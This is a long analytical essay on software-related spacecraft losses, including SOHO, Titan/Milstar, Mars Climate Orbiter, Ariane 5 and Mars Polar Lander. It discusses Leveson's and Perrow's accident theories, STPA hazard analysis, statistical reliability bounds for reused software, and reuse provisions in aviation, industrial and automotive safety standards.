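Leveson compared five software-related space accidents to find what they had in common. They were Ariane 5; Mars Polar Lander; SOHO, a solar observatory whose operators lost contact with it in 1998; a Milstar military satellite that a Titan rocket left in a useless orbit in April 1999; and Mars Climate Orbiter, which reached Mars ten weeks before the lander. She concluded that in most cases the hardware and software met their specifications, and that their combined behaviour caused the loss. The last three cases support this less well than the first two, because each contained a part that somebody had got wrong.

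### SOHO, June 1998

ESA and NASA launched SOHO, the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory, in December 1995. It kept one axis pointed at the Sun and carried three gyros to measure its roll around that axis. Gyro A measured roll in safe mode, a simple emergency state that SOHO entered automatically when it detected a problem. Gyro B detected excessive roll, and gyro C supplied measurements to the on-board computer during thruster manoeuvres. Gyros wear out, and in late 1996, after the European satellite SAX had trouble with its gyros, the operators decided to run SOHO's only when necessary.

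Stopping gyro A was safe only if an automatic function was on to spin it up again when safe mode began. The operators switched this function off during calibrations, so whoever stopped the gyro afterwards had to switch the function back on. A stored command sequence called IRU-REST did both. In February 1997 the contractor's flight operations team added an option for stopping gyro A to a different sequence, A_CONFIG_N, but left out the command that switched the function back on. An engineer from Matra Marconi Space, which led the building of SOHO, had explained this requirement by e-mail, but the person who changed the sequence did not know about it. The sequence kept its old name, and nobody outside the team heard about the change.

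Nobody used the new option for 16 months. On 24 June 1998, a scheduling problem with the antennas on Earth led the team to calibrate the gyros immediately before a thruster manoeuvre instead of a day earlier. They no longer had any reason to stop gyro A, but that day's script still used A_CONFIG_N to stop it.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:16 | Gyro B's reading is 20 times too high because of an error in another command sequence, and SOHO enters safe mode |
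| 22:20 | The operators have corrected gyro B, and the computer begins the recovery using gyro A, which is not spinning |
| 22:34 | The computer fires thrusters to correct a roll that does not exist |
| 22:35 | Gyro B correctly detects the resulting roll, and SOHO enters safe mode again |
| 23:53 | The operators decide that gyro B is faulty and switch it off |
| 00:35 | The thrusters start to spin SOHO up again |
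| 00:38 | SOHO enters safe mode for the third time, still without a working gyro A |
| 00:43 | Contact ends |

The thrusters fired because the computer was correcting for gyro drift. A working gyro gives a small false reading even when the spacecraft is not rolling, and the computer subtracts it. For gyro A, the operators had set this value at about 0.0000028 radians per second. The stopped gyro read zero, so the subtraction left an apparent steady roll, which added up to about 0.14 degrees over the 14 minutes before the thrusters fired. Gyro A could not register the roll that the thrusters then caused, so the computer received no data showing that the firing was making things worse.

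The joint investigation board's report (NASA/ESA, 1998), published that August, concluded that there were no anomalies on board. For more than five hours, the operators could have prevented the loss of contact by checking whether gyro A was spinning. Safe mode could protect SOHO for at least 48 hours, but they began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. They should also have convened a formal review before declaring that a key component had failed. By December, according to NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998), SOHO was observing the Sun again with all its instruments, though it had no spare roll gyro left.

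Whether a part failed on SOHO depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Nothing broke on the spacecraft, but the stored sequences were also software, and A_CONFIG_N omitted a command needed to keep the spacecraft safe. An analyst who includes the ground system finds at least two faulty parts.

### Titan IVB-32 and Milstar, April 1999

On 30 April 1999 a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage took off from Cape Canaveral carrying the third Milstar communications satellite. The satellite had cost about $800 million and the launcher $433 million. The Centaur's navigation unit contained a filter that smoothed the measured roll rate to stop the vehicle from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite. The satellite's manufacturer had found the filter unnecessary, but the programme kept it on the first and later Milstar flights for "consistency".

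When an engineer typed in the filter's constants, one that should have been −1.992476 became −0.1992476. The filter then gave a roll rate of zero or nearly zero, whatever the Centaur was doing. An invented filter of a common type shows how one misplaced decimal point can have this effect. Suppose the filter calculates each new output as 1.992476 times the last output, minus 0.992504 times the one before that, plus 0.000028 times the new measurement. If the vehicle rolls steadily at 1 degree per second, the output settles at the value y for which

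y = 1.992476y − 0.992504y + 0.000028

This gives y = 1, which is correct. With 0.1992476 in place of the first number, the equation becomes 1.793y = 0.000028, so y is about 0.000016, and the roll practically disappears from the data.

Without a usable roll rate, the flight control software sent the wrong commands, and the Centaur rolled back and forth. After the first engine burn, its thrusters used almost 85 per cent of their propellant to steady it. It became unstable again in the second burn and tumbled through the third. Milstar ended up in an orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles high instead of one at 22,300 miles.

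Several checks could have caught the typing error:

- The engineer's supervisor did not check the typed value.
- Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, tested the system with a simulation file and not with the values loaded for flight.
- The contractor hired for independent verification tested the filter with default values.
- Quality assurance staff confirmed that the form listing the constants had all its signatures.
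- On launch day, software that checked the gyros also used default constants, and its result was normal.

A week before the launch, an engineer at the launch site noticed that the roll rates were much too low. She left a voicemail for Lockheed Martin's control engineers in Denver and e-mailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. The Denver engineers and her supervisor later agreed by telephone that the new flight values would explain the change. Nobody in Denver spoke to her or asked to see the data.

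Leveson describes this accident as an interaction between the filter's software and the flight control software, neither of which failed, because both worked correctly with the instructions and data they had. That is true of the programs, but the file of constants did not match the value that the control engineers had designed, so it makes more sense to call the file a component that failed. She is more cautious when she compares the five accidents, allowing that the Titan case may be an exception because it came from a typing error.

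### Mars Climate Orbiter, September 1999

Spinning wheels kept Mars Climate Orbiter pointed in the right direction. Sunlight pressing on its single, off-center solar panel gradually sped the wheels up, so the orbiter occasionally fired small thrusters while slowing the wheels down. Each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground, SM_FORCES, calculated these pushes for the navigators at JPL.

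A written interface specification required the results in newton-seconds, but the program gave them in pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) identifies this unit error as the root cause of the loss.

The software came from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor. Leveson relays the developers' account of how the error arose. The old thruster equation included the factor of 4.45, but no clear comment pointed it out. The new orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so the team replaced the equation with the manufacturer's, which was in English units, and lost the factor. They then tested the program against hand calculations that contained the same mistake. For a push of 10 pound-seconds, for example, both would give 10, so the test would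 pass, although the correct entry was 44.5.

James Oberg, a writer on spaceflight, claimed that JPL had never specified the units. NASA's board found that it had. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* gives the board some support by reporting that Global Surveyor's data exchanges were exclusively metric.

The error mattered more on the orbiter than it would have on Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter's lopsided panel made it fire its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. According to NASA, the navigators assumed that much of the orbiter was similar to Global Surveyor and so learned too little about it.

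The navigators could not use the files for the first four months of the flight because of formatting errors. Within a week of starting to use them in April, they noticed that something was wrong with the modelled pushes. They could not see the full effect because the thrusters acted mostly at right angles to the line between the orbiter and Earth, and radio tracking measures speed only along that line. Software on the orbiter was calculating the same pushes correctly and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. They discussed the discrepancies informally and did not use the project's system for reporting problems.

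The orbiter was supposed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. During the final week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before the main engine fired it was as low as 110. The orbiter could survive down to about 80. Later calculations with the correct units gave an altitude of 57.

Engineers on Ariane 5 left inherited software unchanged because a change might introduce an error, while engineers on Mars Climate Orbiter introduced an error when they made a necessary change to inherited software. Testing the complete ground software against the interface specification would have had a good chance of finding that error, but NASA's board found no sign that anyone had done this.

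### Which parts were wrong

The table compares the five cases. "Written document" means whatever a tester could have checked the part against.

| Accident | Did each part meet its written document? | Was the document right? | What did the project reuse? | Which check was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Yes, as far as anyone knows, for the parts that caused the loss | No. It left out the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception | The inertial reference system from Ariane 4 | A test of that system on the new trajectory |
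| SOHO, 1998 | No. A command sequence lacked a required command | Yes. The user's manual pointed to a sequence that included it | An old command sequence with a new option | Outside review of the change |
| Titan IVB-32, 1999 | No. One constant was ten times too small | Yes for the constant, but nobody had documented how to produce the file | A filter that the satellite did not need | A test with the values loaded for flight |
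| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | No. A file was in the wrong units | Yes, according to NASA's board | Software from Mars Global Surveyor with a new equation | A complete test of the ground software |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Probably, going by the wording | No. It left out the sentence about height | Nothing that the investigators blamed | A repeat of the leg test, or a test with a brief false signal |

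Only Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander fit the definition of a component-interaction accident, and neither fits it perfectly. Leveson wrote that in all five accidents, except perhaps Titan, the software did exactly what its designers required and the requirements were wrong. For Mars Climate Orbiter, NASA's board found instead that the requirement was right and the programmers had not followed it. Leveson's claim holds for SOHO only if the changed command sequence does not count as software.

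To support her broader argument beyond these five cases, she cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The study is better evidence than a handful of famous accidents, although it covers errors that engineers caught before launch.

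These losses had causes beyond the failed parts. On Titan, a correct default value hid the wrong value from at least two separate checks. On Mars Climate Orbiter, an error in a test calculation matched the error in the program. The faulty part explains how each loss began, but the people who could have stopped it lacked information that someone else on the project had.

### A dispute over the word "failure"

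The table treats a part as sound if it meets its written specification, even when the specification is wrong. Computer scientists who study dependability often define failure differently. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) say a system fails when the service it delivers to its users departs from the correct service. This can happen because the system violates its specification, or because the specification does not properly describe what the system is for. They call the cause a fault, and a mistake in the requirements counts as one.

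By these definitions, Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander both had faults in their specifications, and "accidents without failure" is a misleading description. Ariane 5's inertial reference system failed when it stopped giving the rocket its attitude, whatever its specification said about exceptions. This view is sensible, because a company that supplies a useless product should not escape criticism just because the product met a bad specification, and an investigator who looks only for broken parts may overlook the specification.

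Using the word "failure" for both kinds also has a drawback. A tester can check a part against its specification before an accident, but has no document against which to check the specification itself. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues accept that people may recognise a failure of this second kind only from its consequences. When one word covers both, people may take "the part did not fail its tests" as evidence that the specification was right. Engineers made a similar mistake on Ariane 5 when they left the real units out of the full simulations, partly because the units had already passed their own tests.

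The two vocabularies give the same account of what happened but differ on whether the person who writes the specification makes part of the product or only describes it. The narrow meaning is more useful in a contract, since a supplier needs to know what it has promised to deliver, but the broad meaning is safer in an accident investigation because it keeps the specification among the possible causes.

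### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow had offered a general theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written largely in response to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. There, a relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped. Operators misread the state of the reactor and reduced the emergency cooling. Each problem was fairly small, and the operators had no good way to see how the problems fitted together.

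Perrow called this a system accident and traced it to two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling when one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few ways to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts affect one another in predictable ways. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down another. He expected system accidents in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants.

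Perrow defines a system accident differently from Leveson. For him, it involves several failures that interact unexpectedly, and a failure can lie in the design, the equipment, the procedures, the operators, the supplies or the environment. He therefore never needed to claim that every part worked. SOHO fits his definition well because it involved two faulty command sequences and a wrong decision by its operators. Mars Climate Orbiter fits it less well because a single wrong unit led fairly directly to the loss.

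The coupling also varied widely. Ariane 5 began to break up about two seconds after its first inertial unit stopped, and Mars Polar Lander fell for about as long. But SOHO's operators had more than five hours and a safe mode designed to give them two days, the Titan team had a week after the first warning, and the orbiter's navigators had five months. In these three cases, people had time to intervene but did not use it well.

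Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He doubted that better training or extra safety devices could prevent them, because each new device adds interactions. Tight coupling calls for strict central procedures, since there is no time to improvise, but complexity calls for operators who can respond freely to surprises, and Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons and restrict some other technologies.

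Leveson agrees with much of the diagnosis and also traces system accidents to interactive complexity and tight coupling. She argues that software lets engineers build systems too complex for anyone to anticipate every interaction. She also cites a case where a safety device caused problems, an experimental aircraft studied by NASA that carried two versions of its control software. Every software problem in flight testing came from the program that managed the two versions.

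But the cases also give a reason to doubt Perrow's pessimism. Titan's filter and Ariane 5's alignment function had no use on the flights they ruined. The programmes kept both to stay consistent with earlier versions, so some of the complexity was optional. Removing the unneeded function would have prevented both accidents, though it would not protect a system whose complexity is unavoidable.

### Safety as a control problem

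Leveson proposed a different accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She objected to explaining an accident as a chain of events because the investigator has to decide where the chain begins. For example, when American fighters shot down American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, the official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to change to the required radio frequency. A separate account found that their commander had exempted helicopters from this requirement to deal with another safety problem. An investigator who traced the chain back only as far as the radio frequency would blame the pilots for following orders.

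STAMP starts from safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold for the system to stay safe, such as "the power is off whenever the door to the high-voltage equipment is open". An accident happens when the system does not enforce a constraint. Controllers, which may be programs, operators, managers or regulators, enforce the constraints. Each level of control limits what the level below may do by sending it instructions, and receives feedback from it.

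A controller also needs a process model, an internal picture of what it controls. A thermostat's model consists of the current temperature and the desired one. A program or a person with a wrong model can act quite sensibly on it and still cause an accident. Leveson takes four conditions for effective control from control theory and treats accidents as cases where one or more of them did not hold. On Mars Polar Lander they work out as follows:

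- The controller needs a goal. The software specification left out the rule against using the leg sensors above 40 metres.
- It needs to be able to act. The touchdown program could stop the engines, so this condition held.
- It needs an accurate process model. The value "landed" was TRUE while the lander was in the air.
- It needs feedback that reveals the true state. The leg sensors could not distinguish a landing from the jolt of unfolding, although the radar had just measured a height of 40 metres when the program acted.

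The same idea applies to people. Leveson counted five wrong models among the Titan launch staff and their equipment. For example, the launch crew did not know that the gyro-checking software used default constants, and the Denver engineers assumed that somebody had verified the flight values.

STAMP also covers broken parts, treating them as cases where maintenance, manufacturing or design did not control a hazard. This breadth is convenient but makes the theory hard to test, since almost any accident can count as inadequate control of something. Its usefulness depends on what engineers find when they use it before an accident.

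### The engine shutdown command, step by step

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP that serves that purpose. It has four steps, and the command that stopped Mars Polar Lander's engines is a good example for illustrating them.

First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the matching constraints. Here the loss is the destruction of the lander. The hazards include hitting the ground too fast and tipping over after landing. The constraint for the first hazard is that the lander must touch down at a speed its legs can absorb.

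Second, the analyst draws the control structure. The touchdown program commands the engines, and the leg sensors and the radar send it feedback. Above the program are the engineers who wrote it, then Lockheed Martin's managers, then JPL.

Third, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Way the command can be unsafe | Effect on the lander | Constraint |
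|---|---|---|
| The program does not give it | The engines keep running on the ground and may tip the lander over | The program must stop the engines after touchdown |
| The program gives it in the wrong situation | The engines stop in the air and the lander falls | The program must not stop the engines before a leg has touched the ground |
| The program gives it too early, too late or out of order | The lander falls the last part of the way, or tips over | The command must come within 50 milliseconds after touchdown |
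| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, if one command shuts the engines down for good | None |

The analyst can put numbers on "too early". A lander that stops its engines one metre up, while descending at its planned landing speed of 2.4 metres per second, hits the ground at

v = √(2.4² + 2 × 3.7 × 1) ≈ 3.6 metres per second

The legs then have to absorb 2.3 times the planned energy. Someone would have to ask the leg designers whether they could.

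In the fourth step, the analyst looks for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command. The program stops the engines in the air if "landed" is TRUE for a leg that has not landed. This could happen if a sensor is stuck on, which the health check at 40 metres would catch, or if a sensor switches on briefly above that height and the program stores the reading and never corrects it. To judge whether the second scenario is realistic, the analyst has to ask the sensor engineer when a sensor can switch on without touching anything. That engineer had missed the code walkthrough. His answer would have led to a further constraint, that the program must discard every reading from above 40 metres, and to a written reason for it.

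This analysis is easy to write now because anyone who knows how the lander crashed will choose the right command, think of the brief signal, and stop at the right scenario. An analyst in 1997 would have had hundreds of commands to consider and no hint about which one mattered. The same objection applies to Leveson's study of Titan, which she wrote with the accident report available.

The objection is stronger because JPL's engineers, using the older method, had already included a premature touchdown signal in their fault tree. They accepted a wrong description of the software, and an STPA analyst could have done the same. The fault was in how the controller updated its model, and STPA might have done better because it directs attention there, but that is a guess.

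### Comparing the methods

A fairer test gives people systems to analyse without telling them what will go wrong. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 bachelor's and master's students at the University of Stuttgart apply STPA, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to three systems: train door control, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warning. They compared how well each method helped the students identify software safety requirements.

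Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found no statistically significant difference in how applicable, understandable or easy to use the methods were. The methods did differ significantly in effectiveness and efficiency. STPA covered a wider variety of software safety requirements than either of the older methods, but it took longer for people with little or no experience.

The result favours STPA where its supporters expect it to be strongest, but the evidence is limited. With so few participants, only a large difference is likely to be significant, so the students' similar ratings don't establish that the methods are equally easy. Students may also differ from engineers who have drawn fault trees for years. The experiment measured the requirements people wrote, which are useful only if someone builds and tests the software to meet them.

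The extra time could be a serious obstacle in practice, especially on a project as short of staff as Mars '98.

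## Rules for reusing software and what a clean record proves

Reusing software can save time on a project as short of staff as Mars '98. In her comparison of the five spacecraft losses, Leveson writes that software's safe use in another environment "provides no information about its safety in the current one", although engineers often trust software because it has run elsewhere without trouble. She adds that reused software is probably less safe, because its designers made their decisions for a different system, but she gives no figures.

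Managers on two of the five projects relied on a clean record. The Titan programme office considered the Centaur's software mature and stable, with no past problems, so it put its limited resources into hardware. Since 1994 it had halved its support for monitoring how contractors developed and tested the software. On Mars Climate Orbiter, technical managers accepted the argument that the thruster software was "just like" Mars Global Surveyor's and did not examine it closely.

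Statisticians who assess nuclear plants and vehicles treat a clean record as evidence whose strength they can calculate, provided that the new use resembles the old one. Bishop (2002) points out in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* that the result of a reliability test is specific to one operational profile.

### How much 100 clean flights show

Suppose a component fails on each use with an unknown probability q, and that the uses are independent. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 5 per cent, 100 clean flights would happen only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so somebody who has seen 100 clean flights can fairly doubt that q is so high. The usual upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of q at which a clean run would have had a 5 per cent chance:

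(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to ln(1/0.05) / n, or about 3/n. A hundred clean flights therefore give a bound of about 3 per cent. The inertial reference system (SRI) had flown on at most 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, which gives about 5 per cent. Even for another Ariane 4, the flight record alone could not rule out a failure rate of one launch in twenty.

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation for the computers that shut down a reactor in an emergency. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that engineers put the protection system of the Sizewell B power station in England through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. At 99 per cent confidence the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and 4.6/5,000 is just under one in 1,000. Much stronger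 claims are impractical to support this way, because showing a failure probability below one in a billion, even at 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion trials without a failure.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent. Runs of the Therac-25's setup routine were not, because its program skipped the turntable check on every 256th run. A tester who ran the routine 200 times, restarted the machine, which set the counter back to zero, and did this 1,000 times would see 200,000 clean runs and calculate a bound of 0.0015 per cent. The true rate in long use is 1 in 256, or 0.39 per cent, which is 260 times that bound.

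The independence assumption is easier to defend at a nuclear plant, because operators normally reset the protection system after each shutdown, so its software always starts from the same state. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, apply the independent model to self-driving vehicles and point out that a vehicle in a simpler environment, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, is easier to assess. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can do without the assumption by building any doubts about it into the calculation, though the assessor still has to decide how large those doubts are.

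### When the mix of inputs changes

To see what happens when a component moves, an analyst can sort its possible inputs into classes. The overall probability of failure is then

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that belong to class i and qᵢ is the probability that the component fails on an input from that class. The p values together are the operational profile. Moving the component changes them, but as long as "failure" still means the same thing, it leaves the q values alone.

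Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example with 3,000 tests and no failures. In the new use, class 3 becomes ten percentage points more common and class 5 ten points less common.

| Input class | Clean tests | Share of the tests | Share in the new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

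Under the old profile the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Under the new one it is 4 per cent, forty times higher, although the software is the same and has never failed. The bound rises because class 3 had only six tests. Software with a 39 per cent failure rate in that class would still pass all six about 5 per cent of the time, so six clean tests cannot exclude that rate. Class 3 makes up 10.2 per cent of the new profile, and 39 per cent of 10.2 per cent is 4 per cent.

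Bishop and Povyakalo also give a quick formula that never understates the bound. It multiplies the old bound by the largest factor by which any class's share has grown. Class 3's share has grown by a factor of 51, so the formula gives about 5 per cent, slightly more than the exact answer. This is equivalent to counting only 3,000/51, or about 59, of the 3,000 tests.

A modest amount of extra testing can prevent this if someone expects it. With 300 extra tests in class 3, the bound rises by a factor of at most 2.3 when any one class becomes ten percentage points more common. With 300 extra tests in every class, a 50% increase in the total, the bound does not rise.

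The method works only if the rare inputs have their own class. If the analyst had merged classes 3 and 5, the combined class would have 1,506 tests and a share of 50.2 per cent both before and after the move. The analyst would see no change in the profile and would go on quoting 0.1 per cent.

### An input the component had never met

For the SRI, the classes that mattered were flights on which the horizontal bias (BH) fitted into 16 bits and flights on which it did not. Every flight in the second class fails, because both units shut down. The formula becomes

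Q = (share of flights where BH fits) × (failure rate when it fits) + (share where it overflows) × 1

On Ariane 4 the overflow share was zero, so the second term was also zero and the flight record measured the first. On Ariane 5's normal trajectory, the overflow share and Q were both 1. The loss of Flight 501 did not invalidate the Ariane 4 bound, because it was no evidence that the next Ariane 4 was more likely to fail.

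The same reasoning gives a bound for any component that meets some untested inputs. Nothing limits the failure rate on those inputs, so the analyst has to assume that all of them fail. If they make up a share p of the new use, the bound is

p + (1 − p) × 3/n

After 100 clean uses, this gives 3 per cent if the new use brings no untested inputs, about 4 per cent if one input in a hundred is untested, 13 per cent if one in ten is, and 100 per cent if all are. A bound of 100 per cent means only that the record can't rule out that the component will fail.

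Leveson's "no information" is therefore right when every use of the new system falls outside the old experience, as on Ariane 5, but too strong when the uses overlap. Still, an analyst needs a value of p to claim any of the benefit, and getting one requires comparing the two contexts. Without that comparison the record supports no figure, so her rule is a sensible default.

Bishop rescales a reliability bound by how often each segment of a program runs in the new use, and Bishop and Povyakalo show that their formula also works with code segments. For Ariane 5, sorting by code instead of by input would have been misleading. The segment that converted BH ran for about 40 seconds of flight on both rockets, so by that measure Ariane 5 would have looked much like Ariane 4.

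### The same output in a different system

The profile formula also assumes that an output that did no harm before will do no harm now. A statistician who counted injuries on the Therac-20 would have found none and calculated a low bound. That bound would have been correct for the program with its protective circuits, but the q values for the program alone were higher, and nobody had measured them.

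This is Leveson's main reason for distrusting the record, and why she considers a safety analysis in the new context mandatory. She does not think testing alone is enough, but she does not conclude that engineers should stop reusing software.

She admits that the analysis is expensive and that complex designs stretch current methods. To keep it feasible, she wants reused software to contain only the functions the new system needs. Commercial software conflicts with this because vendors add features to sell the same product for many purposes. If the analysis costs too much, she suggests that writing new software may be the right choice.

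### Aviation: credit that the next user has to earn

Most aviation software comes from existing systems, according to *Software Reuse*, O'Reilly's chapter in a book on safety-critical software. DO-178C, the current version of the industry's main software standard, sets objectives for developing and checking airborne software. Under it, a company that moves previously developed software to a new aircraft or computer must work out which evidence from the earlier approval still holds. The company may offer the software's service history in place of some of the missing evidence, but it must show that the earlier environment is relevant to the new one.

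The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in more detail how one company's software can enter another company's aircraft. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) is an advisory circular, so companies may choose another method, and the FAA still lists it as active. It deals with components such as operating systems and software libraries, and divides the work as follows:

- The developer states, for each DO-178B objective, whether it claims full, partial or no credit, and what it assumes about how others will use the component.
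- The developer analyses any behaviour of the component that could harm its users, and describes the inputs it needs and their characteristics.
- The integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, confirms that each assumption holds. If one does not, the integrator loses the credit that depended on it.
- The integrator looks into the component's record in service for safety problems, and reports new ones to the developer and the authority.

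If the first project succeeds, the FAA writes an acceptance letter. The letter typically lists the assumptions and known limitations and stresses that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. The FAA expects developers to fall short on some objectives because they rarely know the system requirements. For example, a developer usually can't confirm that its design decisions are safe for the aircraft. The rule that an SRI should shut down after any exception was one such decision, and its safety depended on what the second SRI was doing.

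The circular does create an incentive like the one Ariane's engineers faced. An unchanged component can keep its acceptance, but a changed one must be accepted again. This is reasonable, given what a changed equation did to Mars Climate Orbiter, but it rewards people for leaving unneeded code in place.

The FAA's *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Software and Computing System Safety* (2006), which draws partly on Leveson's accident studies, makes rocket operators responsible for the software they reuse, whoever wrote it. Under the guide, they should compare how the old and new systems use the software. For safety-critical functions, they should also check whether the old design assumptions are still correct and whether the operating conditions have changed.

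The guide also recommends that a computer use no more than 80 per cent of its capacity under the heaviest load. The Ariane programme had the same target, and its engineers left three conversions unprotected to meet it. The guide asks for checks on out-of-range inputs as well, so an operator who follows all of it cannot skip those checks to meet the load limit.

### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets a company argue that a component is "proven in use". The company has to show from the component's past operation that dangerous design faults are unlikely, and that the past conditions of use were the same as the new ones or close to them. It has to analyse any differences.

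The standard treats statistical testing in a similar way. Bishop and Povyakalo list the five assumptions it attaches to the method for systems that act only on rare demands:

1. The tests have the same distribution as the demands in real operation.
2. The test runs are statistically independent.
3. Somebody or something reliably detects any failure.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. None of them fails.

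If each Ariane 4 flight counts as a test, the SRI met the fifth assumption but not the fourth, since it had at most 57 flights. On Ariane 5 it was far from meeting the first. The Therac-20 in Chicago did not meet the third, because the error kept blowing fuses there and nobody recognised it as a software failure.

Carmakers can make a similar argument under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Its guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), include a worked example with an analysis of changes and target values.

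As written, these rules are strict and close to the statisticians' position, because a record counts only for similar conditions. Their weakness is that an assessor has to decide which differences matter before judging whether conditions are similar, and the Ariane partners had already decided that BH had a large margin.

### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262 also covers components that have no record yet. A supplier may develop a chip or a program as a "safety element out of context" before any carmaker has ordered it. The supplier doesn't know which vehicle will use it, so it makes assumptions about the vehicle and writes them down.

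Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), an explainer by a testing company, separates assumptions of use from assumptions of environment. Assumptions of use are conditions the supplier expects the finished vehicle to meet, such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the car. Assumptions of environment concern interfaces, electrical characteristics, communication protocols and environmental limits. In its broader sense, the term "assumptions of use" covers both.

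The supplier passes on its assumptions about the vehicle in a safety manual, which explains how the carmaker must integrate, configure and test the part. If the actual vehicle differs from the assumed one, engineers analyse the effect. According to Embitel, which sells automotive engineering services, they may find the difference acceptable and change nothing, or they may change the vehicle's design, its safety concept or the component itself.

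For the SRI, an entry in such a manual might have read: "During the first 50 seconds of flight mode, the horizontal bias must stay between −32,768 and 32,767. The launcher's designer must confirm this for every planned trajectory." Under design by contract, the first sentence would have been a precondition in the code. The second goes further than a precondition because it makes the launcher's designer responsible for checking the limit before the flight.

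Even software with no safety function can need conditions of use in its safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, calls such software "implicitly safe" if, under the conditions in its safety manual, it has dependable timing and tolerates its input signals. The alignment function in Ariane 5's inertial reference system (SRI) did nothing useful in flight, and by this definition it would have been implicitly safe only if the horizontal bias value (BH) stayed in range.

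### Whether the rules would have prevented the two losses

None of these rules applied to either spacecraft. DO-178B dates from 1992 but covers aircraft, and the other rules came into use later. The answers in the table are therefore guesses about what engineers would have done under the rules.

| Rule | Ariane 5 | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| FAA circular on reusable components | Probably, through its treatment of unused functions and out-of-range inputs | Does not apply, since no investigator blamed reused software |
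| Service history and "proven in use" | Yes, if an assessor had compared the trajectories | Does not apply, since the landing software had no record |
| Safety element out of context | Possibly, if the supplier had recorded the limit on BH | Possibly, if the engineers had treated the legs and sensors as such an element |
| FAA guide for launch vehicles | Probably, if the operator had checked the old design assumptions | Possibly, through its general advice on testing |

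Two of the FAA circular's provisions give it an advantage in the Ariane 5 case because they don't depend on anyone suspecting BH. Reused components often contain functions that the next system does not need, and the circular requires the developer and integrator to identify them and show how they are switched off. Applied to Ariane 5, that requirement should have led the programme to the alignment function even if nobody had thought about the 16-bit limit.

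The circular also requires robustness tests with out-of-range data. A tester who fed the SRI an excessive horizontal velocity would have seen it shut down. But the specification required a shutdown after an exception, so the tester could have recorded a pass. Someone would still have had to ask whether the new rocket could reach that velocity.

The problems Garlington raised about contracts would also have applied to recorded assumptions. The supplier would have had to recognise the limit as an assumption, and the launcher's designers would have had to check it against the trajectory they had left out of the specification. The rules help most with the second step. Under the circular, an integrator could claim no credit for an assumption it had not validated, so leaving out the trajectory would have had consequences for the programme before the launch. But an assessor might not have insisted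 on validation, since all the partners had agreed to the omission.

The landing software on Mars Polar Lander was, as far as the investigators reported, written for that mission, so there was no earlier record to misjudge. Recording assumptions could still have helped. The program relied on the assumption that a working sensor gives two "on" readings in a row only when its leg is on the ground. If anyone had written this down and shown it to the sensor engineer, he could probably have corrected it at once. Programmers rarely write down assumptions that seem obvious to them, as this one may have.

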